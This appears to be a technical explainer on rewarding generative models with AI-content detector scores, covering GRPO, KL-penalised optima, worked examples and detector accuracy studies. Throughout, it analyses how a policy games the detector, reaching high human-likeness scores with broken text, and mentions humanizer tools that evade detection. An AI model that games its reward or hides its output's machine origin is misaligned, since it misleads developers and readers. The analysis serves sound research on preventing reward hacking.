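# AI-Content Detectors as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: How Models Game Them and How to Prevent It

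## What a detector term is and why developers add one

An AI-content detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a machine, rather than a person, produced a text or image. Teachers, publishers and online platforms use detectors to check where work came from. Some developers of generative models also use them in training, rewarding the model when a detector classifies its output as human-made. The part of the reward that comes from the detector is called the detector term. Developers add it hoping the model will write less like a chatbot or make pictures that look less like renderings.

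Some familiar complaints about AI writing can be checked by counting. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) sampled 18 language models up to ten times on each of 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay. Depending on the model, they found between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words. The rate never passed 0.041 in four collections of human writing from before ChatGPT, though old typing habits may explain part of the gap. Many models also repeatedly opened with the same five words when given the same prompt. Some earlier signs of AI writing have faded, and the median model now uses "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people do. New signs replace them, and Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) describes a recent habit of constantly re-summarising the key points. AI-generated images have their own signs, such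 as the "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" that Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove in *RealGen*.

A list of banned phrases could counter such habits, but it would go out of date, as the case of "delve" suggests. Human raters would notice new habits, but they are slow and expensive. Models that predict human preferences are cheap but have biases from their training data. Ye and colleagues note that one common image scorer gives higher scores to red tones and another to purple, and that an entirely realistic candid snapshot can score low because it is not pretty. A detector can score every output without a list or raters. For this reason, Ye and colleagues rewarded an image generator with detector scores, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, similarly rewarded a companion chatbot based on a judge model's verdict of "human" or "machine".

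### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses numerical scores to change a model's behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model in training the policy, which can be thought of as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. In each round of training, the policy samples some outputs for a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

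In this loop, the policy learns only from its own samples, so an improvement or a trick has to turn up by chance before training can strengthen it. The reward is also usually a single number for the whole output. If a detector scores one email better than another, the score doesn't indicate whether clearer sentences or a stray comma made the difference.

A widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of outputs, 64 in that paper. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

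Only differences within a group affect training, so a detector term has no influence when every output in the group gets the same detector score. This could happen in practice. Roongta and colleagues sent 18 texts from six models to Pangram, a commercial detector, and it labelled all of them 100 percent AI-generated. The sample is small, but a policy rewarded on scores like these would learn nothing until an output happened to score differently.

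### The combined reward

A detector's approval is rarely all that a developer wants, since an email should also decline the discount. The usual remedy is to add the detector term to a measure of quality and to charge the policy for drifting too far from where it began:

reward = Q + λ × H − β × KL

Q is the rating from a quality scorer, a separate model or test that rates how good or correct an output is. H is the human-likeness score, which is one minus the detector's probability that a machine wrote the output. If that probability is 0.8, H is 0.2. The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda), which sets how much human-likeness counts relative to quality.

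KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the policy with the model from which training started, and it is zero as long as the two are identical. To estimate it, one samples outputs y from the policy for a prompt x and averages the quantity

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the output and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The factor β (beta) sets the size of the charge, and the whole expression β × KL is the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The charge falls on every change alike, good or bad.

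Training recipes handle the KL penalty differently. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the training loss, with β set to 0.04, rather than to the reward used in the group comparison. Some recent recipes omit it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

Suppose a policy writes four emails for one prompt, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. For a single output, the log-ratio above replaces KL. A log-ratio of 2 means the policy is about 7.4 times as likely to write an email as the starting model was.

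| Email | Q | H | Log-ratio | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.9 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.0 | +1.34 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 | −1.34 |

Training makes email A less likely, although it has the highest quality rating, and email C gains the most, although its quality rating is only third. This result depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0.25, emails A, B and C would tie at 0.75, and at any lower value A would have the highest reward. The weight works as an exchange rate between the two scores. At λ = 0.5, a gain of 0.2 in human-likeness adds as much to the reward as a gain of 0.1 in quality. The two scales share no natural unit, and the formula doesn't determine what the rate should be.

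The numbers in the table don't show whether training was right to favour C, because they would be identical in either of these cases. A may be correct but full of stock phrases that the quality scorer ignores, in which case C may well be the better email. Or C may contain an odd phrase that the detector associates with human writing, in which case training has rewarded a defect.

### Three goals behind one score

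The ambiguity arises because developers can want at least three different things from a detector term.

One reason to add a detector term is to get better writing or pictures, meaning work that people would prefer if they did not know its origin. A detector serves this goal only indirectly, because it is meant to distinguish sources rather than judge quality. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists faults such as formulaic structure, poor coherence and unnatural wording, and gives this example: "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." The sentence would be clumsy whether a person or a model wrote it. Human judgement is not a reliable measure here either. Roongta and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs of annotators, asked whether texts were slop, reached agreement scores between −0.15 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

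Another goal is to bring the distribution of a model's responses close to that of human responses. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this goal as making the policy's distribution over responses to each prompt as close as possible to the human distribution, under a chosen measure of distance. This closeness is a property of many outputs together, so it can't be checked from a single story. Damani, Puri and colleagues therefore sampled 200 stories, had a language model label each one on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared the label frequencies with those of human stories.

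The remaining goal, and the only one of the three that a detector measures directly, is to keep text from being recognised as AI-written. The developer, or the developer's customer, wants the label "human" and cares about the text only as a means to it. Being caught can have serious consequences. Semafor credits Pangram with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

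Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. When Damani and colleagues trained a story-writing model only on an AI judge's preferences, it won more comparisons against human stories, but its stories became less varied and less human-like in style. A version trained only on a human-or-machine signal kept the human-like features but did worse with the judge. In all 72 comparisons by Roongta and colleagues, the models used more varied words than the matching human collection, although some human texts were short, which may inflate the difference. A policy would have to use less varied words to match those writers more closely, which few editors would want.

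Learning to evade a detector can also move a policy away from the distribution of human writing. For example, a policy could find one style that the detector always passes and write everything in it. Every output would score 1.0, but no population of people writes that way. Conversely, a model's prose can be easy to detect and still pleasant to read, as Roongta and colleagues remark.

If the average human-likeness score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over a training run, the developer knows only that the detector now responds differently. The cause could be plainer and more specific prose, a quirk that the detector scores wrongly, or a faithful imitation of ordinary office email, including its rambling. Developers need other measurements to tell these apart. Readers can judge the quality of the writing in blind comparisons, feature counts over many samples can show how closely it matches human writing,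 and detectors not used in the reward can test whether it is still recognized as AI-generated.

### Proxies, reward hacking and over-optimisation

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the true reward R*, which the developer would like to maximise, from the proxy reward R, which training maximises instead. Whether the human-likeness score is a proxy depends on the developer's goal. It is a proxy if the goal is better writing or text closer to the human distribution. If the goal is to evade the detector that produces the score, the score is the goal itself, but it becomes a proxy when another detector or an attentive reader judges the text.

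Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. Gaming the detector is a form of reward hacking in which the model's outputs get a higher human-likeness score without becoming better or more natural. The model can do this without planning or intending to. If email C scored well because of an odd phrase, the algorithm would make that phrase more likely, just as it would a real improvement.

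During a training run, the proxy and the true objective rise together at first. Later the proxy keeps rising while the true objective levels off and falls. Over-optimisation is training past that turning point, whereas reward hacking refers to what the outputs do. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has improved on the proxy and will score well on new prompts too, so new prompts alone will not expose the problem if the same detector does the scoring.

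### AUROC and error rates

Experiments with detector terms usually use two measures of how well a detector still separates the policy's outputs from human work. Both measures use detector scores for a set of human texts and a set of machine texts, where a higher score means a text is more likely to be machine-written.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks machine texts above human texts, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of machine texts that the detector flags against the share of human texts that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn machine text scores higher than a randomly drawn human text, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. If a policy matched the human distribution exactly,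 every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5. A policy can also push a detector's AUROC below 0.5, so that its outputs rank as more human than real human texts. This is suspicious, because a true match could produce it only through sampling noise.

Anyone who acts on a detector's score has to pick a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that it catches. False accusations do harm, and the writer Derek Thompson fears "AI-writing witch hunts", according to Semafor. Evaluators therefore often fix the false-positive rate at a low level, such as 1 percent, and report the true-positive rate at that level.

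The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a detector scores 950 human texts at 0.1, another 50 human texts at 0.95, and 1,000 machine texts at 0.8. A random machine text outscores a random human text 95 percent of the time, so the detector has a high AUROC of 0.95. But to flag no more than 1 percent of the human texts, the threshold must be above 0.95, where the detector catches no machine texts. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the detector can catch all the machine texts.

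If many of a policy's outputs score just above the detector's threshold, a small shift in their scores can cut the true-positive rate from near 100 percent to near zero. To interpret such a drop, a reader needs to know which human texts were used to set the threshold and whether the reward included that detector.

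## What an AI-content detector measures and what it misses

A detector's only input is the finished text or image. It infers the origin from features that tend to differ between human and machine work, and the main types of detector derive those features in different ways.

### How detectors work

Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Its chief executive, Max Spero, explains on the podcast Complex Systems (*How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*) that the company collects human texts, such as a Yelp review of a Denny's restaurant or a 500-word school essay on *Moby-Dick*. It asks a language model to write a counterpart to each text with the same subject and format, then trains Pangram to tell the two apart. Because both texts have the same subject, Pangram can't use the subject to distinguish them. The company also looks for human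 texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written and trains on those, a step called hard negative mining (Emi and Spero, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024). Newer versions add human texts that a model has partly edited to the training data (Ronacher, *Interpreting Pangram*, 2026).

Nobody at Pangram picks the features by hand, so the company has to investigate what its own model responds to. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of version 3.3.2. Using activations from after the second layer, they could already tell human from AI text with 83 percent accuracy, which they relate to the fair results that plain word counts give. By layer 24, accuracy was 100 percent on a small test set. Another simple classifier could identify which of six model families had produced an AI text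 up to 91 percent of the time, although Pangram's training had included no labels for model families.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual statistic is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability p to each word given the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words)).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every word 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Models write by choosing words they rate as probable, so their text tends to have low perplexity. A related statistic, burstiness, measures how much the predictability varies across a text, and human writing tends to vary more. The research group Epoch AI says that GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on both statistics. But *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*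 (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) classes GPTZero as a trained detector and contrasts it with "zero-shot" detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT, which use statistical differences between human and machine text without needing many labelled examples.

Predictability is an indirect sign of whether a person or a model wrote a text. Famous human texts are predictable because they appear many times in the models' training data. This may be why some detectors classify the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, an error Spero mentions. An odd word raises perplexity whether it is apt or a mistake.

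General-purpose language models can also act as detectors when asked who wrote a text. Until recently, they did this badly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt and one document at a time, without tools or reference texts. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 percent of the time. On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.

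Prompted judges appeal to developers who need a reward because they can be cheap to run and give reasons for their verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram, and a training run may need to score many outputs. But the reasons a judge gives may not determine its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must predate language models because of a date in it. When it made this argument about AI-written versions of people's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 percent. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

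Image detectors can look for visible flaws or for traces that no viewer would notice. Visible flaws include a hand with six fingers, shadows that fall in different directions, and the oily skin that Ye and colleagues wanted to remove. The invisible traces are statistical patterns in the pixels. A camera sensor adds characteristic noise to a photograph, which a generated image lacks. Many generators also produce a large image by enlarging a small internal grid, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. This pattern stands out when software breaks the image down into its spatial frequencies. Resizing or compressing the file can weaken such traces.

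This difference matters when a detector is used as a reward. To pass a detector of visible flaws, a policy may have to draw better hands, though it could also learn to hide them. To pass a detector of noise and frequency traces, it may only have to change the fine grain of the image in ways a viewer wouldn't notice. According to Spero, Pangram's image detector returns a map of the areas behind its verdict, which might help a developer see what the score depends on.

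### How accurate detectors are

The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary samples. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open-source detector on a corpus of 1,992 passages from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They matched the human passages with text from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They first set each detector's threshold where the gap between true-positive and false-positive rates was largest. That choice can overstate a detector's accuracy, so they also tried externally set thresholds. Either way, Pangram made essentially no errors on medium-length and long passages. It was also the only one of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without missing much AI text.

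Pangram has since released a larger model. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent, about one human text in 24,000, and a false-negative rate of 0.3396 percent. Both rates come from the company's own benchmarks (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, 2026).

The report's AUROC of 0.9916 doesn't fit these two rates. A detector that catches 99.66 percent of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996, because the ROC curve can't fall as the false positive rate rises. The reported AUROC must therefore come from a different set of texts or a different version of the score.

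Outside tests support the low rate of false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. However, the same detector caught only 71 percent of non-English AI text.

Detectors miss AI text much more often when it is less typical. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version before Pangram 4, on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it classified as fully human many abstracts that language models had rewritten, from 26.5 percent in the social sciences to 45.2 percent in the health sciences. Some of these misses may reflect different definitions of AI text. Desai and colleagues note that Pangram is designed to ignore AI editing below a certain amount, whereas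 researchers often count any text that has passed through a model as AI text.

Epoch AI found that detectors miss some passages written entirely by models, so how AI content is defined can't explain those misses. It collected 495 human passages by 99 authors and had three models write new passages in the same genres (blogging, fiction and scientific writing). When the models were given a short, plain prompt, Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero flagged almost all of their passages and none of the human ones. When each model first read five passages by an author and then wrote in that author's style, Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Scientific writing was the hardest genre to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

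The errors more often label AI text as human than the reverse, partly by design. In describing version 3.1, Pangram says it adjusts the model's outputs to avoid false positives. This makes sense for a school, where a false accusation does more harm than a missed AI-written essay. When the detector is used as a reward, missed AI text does more harm because it earns a high human-likeness score.

None of these figures cover models trained against the detector being tested. The closest tests are of "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Pangram says version 4 still catches the AI component in 98.83 percent of cases across 13 common humanizers. But a finished humanizer does not adapt to the detector's response to each rewrite, while a policy in training is scored on every sample and shifts towards whatever scored well.

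A policy can learn to evade a detector even if the detector very rarely misses. If Pangram 4 missed each of the policy's outputs independently at the reported rate of 0.34 percent, about one in five groups of 64 outputs would contain at least one miss. If the outputs in a group were equal in quality, training would make the missed output more likely, and the miss rate would soon rise above 0.34 percent.

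### Text from base models

Language models are usually trained in stages, and detectors respond very differently to the text a model writes after each stage. Pretraining on a huge collection of mostly human text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It typically includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and often reinforcement learning from human preferences.

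Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. They took 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages, including news, book text, encyclopedia articles and abstracts, and kept only the first sentence of each. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B each wrote one continuation of every sentence. The researchers then ran GPTZero and Pangram on the continuations alone and recorded the probability each detector gave to the label "human".

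| Llama-3-8B continuing human sentences | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar with Qwen3-8B and with AI-written opening sentences, although human-written openings made the continuations look slightly more human. The detectors scored only machine-written text, and nobody had trained the base models to evade them.

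To test whether post-training was responsible, Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary educational web text, simply to predict the next word. This restored much of the human-likeness that instruction tuning had removed, again without using a detector in training. They conclude that current detectors respond more to the statistical effects of post-training and the context of a passage than to machine origin in general.

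Other findings fit this reading. Xu and Zubiaga trained an older model, Llama-7B, on human preferences and found that its answers became longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but usually mistook Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude. They suggest that distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, may explain such mistakes. If so, later training can pass the recognisable style from one model to another.

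Pangram's training method offers a simple explanation. The machine half of each pair is a response to a request such as "write a five-star review", so it normally comes from a model that follows instructions. A classifier trained on such pairs learns what assistants sound like. This partly fits Spero's account of how Pangram recognizes text from new models. He says that any model trained on outputs from ChatGPT or Claude picks up their style. He also expects models pretrained on the same large web collection to sound alike. The base-model result is evidence against this second way of recognizing new models, at least for the detectors of early 2026.

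Both models in the experiment are small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues published before Pangram 4, which the company says generalises better to unfamiliar text. The continuation test measured only how human-like the text was, so it doesn't show whether readers would have liked the base models' text. Xu and colleagues leave open whether better post-training methods could avoid such traces.

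Developers who add a detector term to the reward usually start from an instruction-tuned model. The model could raise its detector score by writing more like a base model again. It might drop the stock phrases and constant summaries, as the developer wanted, but it might also stop answering the question or keeping to the requested format. A detector that responds to traces of post-training could reward both kinds of change.

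### Length and context

In July 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer reported in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that Pangram's label for an essay changed with how much of the text it received. Someone had accused deBoer of using AI for the essay, which was from the year before, and pointed to a section of about 300 words. DeBoer says that no AI had any part in it. Pangram labelled the section 100 percent AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the full 5,000-word essay 100 percent human, also with high confidence. When deBoer cut the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human as well.

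Pangram's percentages are the share of a text it attributes to AI, not its confidence, which it reports separately. Even so, the contradiction remains, because an essay can't be entirely human-written if 300 of its words are not. DeBoer also reports that Pangram could label AI text as human when it was placed inside human text, and human text as AI when it was placed inside AI text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) uses exploratory rather than systematic trials of Pangram to question whether its verdicts show a text's origin independently of context.

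*Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* (Masrour, 2025) argues that detection depends on context. In Pangram's data, "delve" appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing, but anyone might use the word once. Pangram therefore refuses texts of fewer than 50 words. On this view, it is partly expected that a detector's verdict will change when the context changes, because more text provides more evidence.

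The company's documents also suggest how Pangram could pass a long essay but flag one of its sections when that section is tested alone. Pangram scores long documents in overlapping or adjacent stretches, called windows. In version 3.1, according to the company, a later step merges windows with similar predictions and removes outliers. That step could remove a single suspicious window among many human-looking ones. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) mentions a new way of dividing documents of more than 450 words, which would have applied to deBoer's essay but not to the section. This explanation is an inference from the documents, and Pangram has not offered it for this case.

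DeBoer's example shows that such contradictions happen, but not how often. Spero puts the false-positive rate at about one in 10,000, and The Decoder reports 120,000 monthly users in June 2026. Even if that rate is correct, the detector would wrongly flag about a dozen texts a month if each user checked one human text. It has trouble more regularly with text that mixes human and AI writing, which Spero himself calls its main area for improvement, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed and found that very few were labeled "AI", but that the false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI.

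When a developer builds a reward from such a detector, the same paragraph may earn a different reward in a short email than in a long report. The developer has to decide whether to score the prompt together with the answer or the answer alone, since the two may give different results. If longer outputs get better scores, the policy can learn to raise its reward by writing more, even if the writing doesn't improve.

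### Telling two sets apart

These weaknesses follow from what a trained detector learns to do. As Fortune (2025) puts it in an explanation of the method, the detector predicts whether a new text more closely resembles the AI examples or the human ones. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of both, the ideal human-likeness score of a text x is

H(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_machine(x)),

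where p_human(x) is the probability of the text in the human collection and p_machine(x) its probability in the machine collection. Only the ratio of the two counts. A text that is 99 times as probable in the human collection scores 0.99, whether it is an everyday email or something that hardly anyone would ever write.

The formula does not measure quality. Quality affects the score only where it differs between the collections, and that difference can favor worse writing. If the human collection contains many hasty restaurant reviews, signs of haste will raise the score. Masrour, Spero and colleagues warn that bullet-point lists, instructions and technical manuals are more likely to cause false positives. A policy rewarded by that detector might learn to avoid lists, even when a reader needs one to follow assembly instructions.

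A real classifier can approximate the formula only where it has examples. Xu and Zubiaga say that trained detectors do reasonably well on new texts that resemble those they learned from. For a text unlike either collection, such as an email full of rare words in an order that no person or chatbot would choose, both probabilities are close to zero and the training data provide almost no information about their ratio. The classifier still returns a number, which may be high. Ordinary accuracy tests seldom include such texts because their samples come from people and existing models. A policy in training can produce them, and the human-likeness score alone does nothing to prevent it.

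## How training turns the detector's score into a target

Training multiplies the probability of high-scoring outputs, so a detector's error of mistaking some broken text for human writing can matter even though the policy hardly ever produces such text at first. When the developer uses a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the multiplier.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of an output y, r(y) its reward, and π(y) its probability under the policy in training. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

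J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of which distribution does this best. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution, π*, and then

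J = −β × KL(π, π*) + β log Z.

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is largest when π equals π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In words, the new probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets it as Bayesian inference, where the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. Under this interpretation, a developer who rewards human-likeness treats the detector's score as evidence about which texts are good,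 and a smaller β gives that evidence more weight.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

A fixed difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. Suppose b starts out R times as likely as a, but a's reward is higher by Δ. Then a overtakes b once β falls below Δ / log R. Because log R grows very slowly with R, a bad output's initial rarity offers only limited protection against it.

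### Three kinds of text

Suppose the human-likeness score is the entire reward and the policy can answer a prompt with three kinds of text. True quality is the rating careful readers would give, from 0 to 1.

| Kind of text | Starting probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant prose | 0.9000 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Good natural prose | 0.0999 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Broken text that the detector takes for human | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

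At β = 0.1, the factor exp(score/β) is about 1.65 for the assistant prose, 1,097 for the natural prose and 19,930 for the broken text. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1.48, 109.6 and 1.99, which add up to 113. Dividing by that sum gives the optimal shares. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table:

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant prose | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0% |
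| Good natural prose | 10% | 18% | 97% | 6% |
| Broken text | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% | 94% |
| Mean human-likeness score | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Mean true quality | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| KL from the start | 0 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 8.6 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.1, the detector term does what the developer hoped, and the policy replaces its assistant prose with good natural prose. Mean quality peaks at about 0.89 near β = 0.12. Broken text becomes more common than natural prose below β = 0.29 / log 999, or about 0.042, and by β = 0.03 the policy writes little else. The mean detector score rises throughout.

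Making the broken text rarer would not help much. Even if the natural prose started out a billion times as likely as the broken text, rather than 999 times, β would only have to fall below 0.014.

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a real detector. Weakening the restraint on the model helped it fool the detector but eventually led to nonsensical text, and the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 9.5 to 29.8.

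The collapse in the example depends on the gap between 0.70 and 0.99. When two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the natural prose also scored 0.99, the broken text would remain 999 times rarer. A developer could get the same result by capping the score at 0.70, but this requires knowing what good natural prose scores, which may differ between prompts. A reliable quality scorer could also offset the broken text's higher detector score.

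An identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why training on human preferences makes models more inclined to agree with their users, explains why quality first rises and then falls. For any trait g of the outputs, such as quality or length,

change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting model's outputs. The average goes up if outputs with more of the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). At a large β, common texts determine the covariance. In the example, the natural prose has both a higher score and a higher quality than the assistant prose, so quality improves. At a small β, exp(r/β) is so large for the broken text that this one rare case outweighs everything else, and the covariance turns negative.

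A check on ordinary samples would therefore falsely reassure the developer. The correlation between score and quality is 0.96 among the starting policy's outputs, so the detector would look like an excellent substitute for human readers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such reversals to strong optimisation, which pushes the policy towards kinds of output that hardly appeared in the evaluator's training data.

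### From the optimum to a training run

The formula describes the end point of training. A real run may stop long before that, but the policies it passes through can resemble the optima for decreasing values of β. In an idealised run without a KL penalty, each step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(η × reward), for a small step size η, and then rescales. After T steps, the total factor is exp(Tη × reward), which gives the optimal policy for β = 1/(Tη). With η = 0.1, the policy would match the β = 0.1 column of the table after 100 steps and the β = 0.03 column after about 333. Training for longer in such a run has the same effect as lowering β, so a single run can show both the improvement and the collapse.

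If each output has a 0.0001 probability of being the broken text, about one in every 157 groups of 64 outputs would contain it. That is rare, but a long run samples many thousands of groups.

Once a broken text turns up, GRPO's advantage calculation gives it a large boost. If 63 outputs in a group have the same score and one scores higher, the higher one gets an advantage of about 7.9 however large its lead is, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A broken text that scores 0.71 among natural texts that all score 0.70 would get the same advantage as one that scores 0.99.

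Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty, because it has roughly the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The scores in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.2 at the start, so the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* would work like a β of 0.008 on the original scale, well below the 0.042 at which the broken text takes over. As the policy's outputs become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens further. It is therefore hard to predict how tightly a β copied from another recipe will constrain this policy.

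### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of this rise and fall. The study used models of the GPT-3 family to test how far one can optimise against a learned reward before true quality suffers. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labelled which output was better in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

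They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the selected outputs' distribution from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

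best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Both curves rise from zero to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

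Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope.

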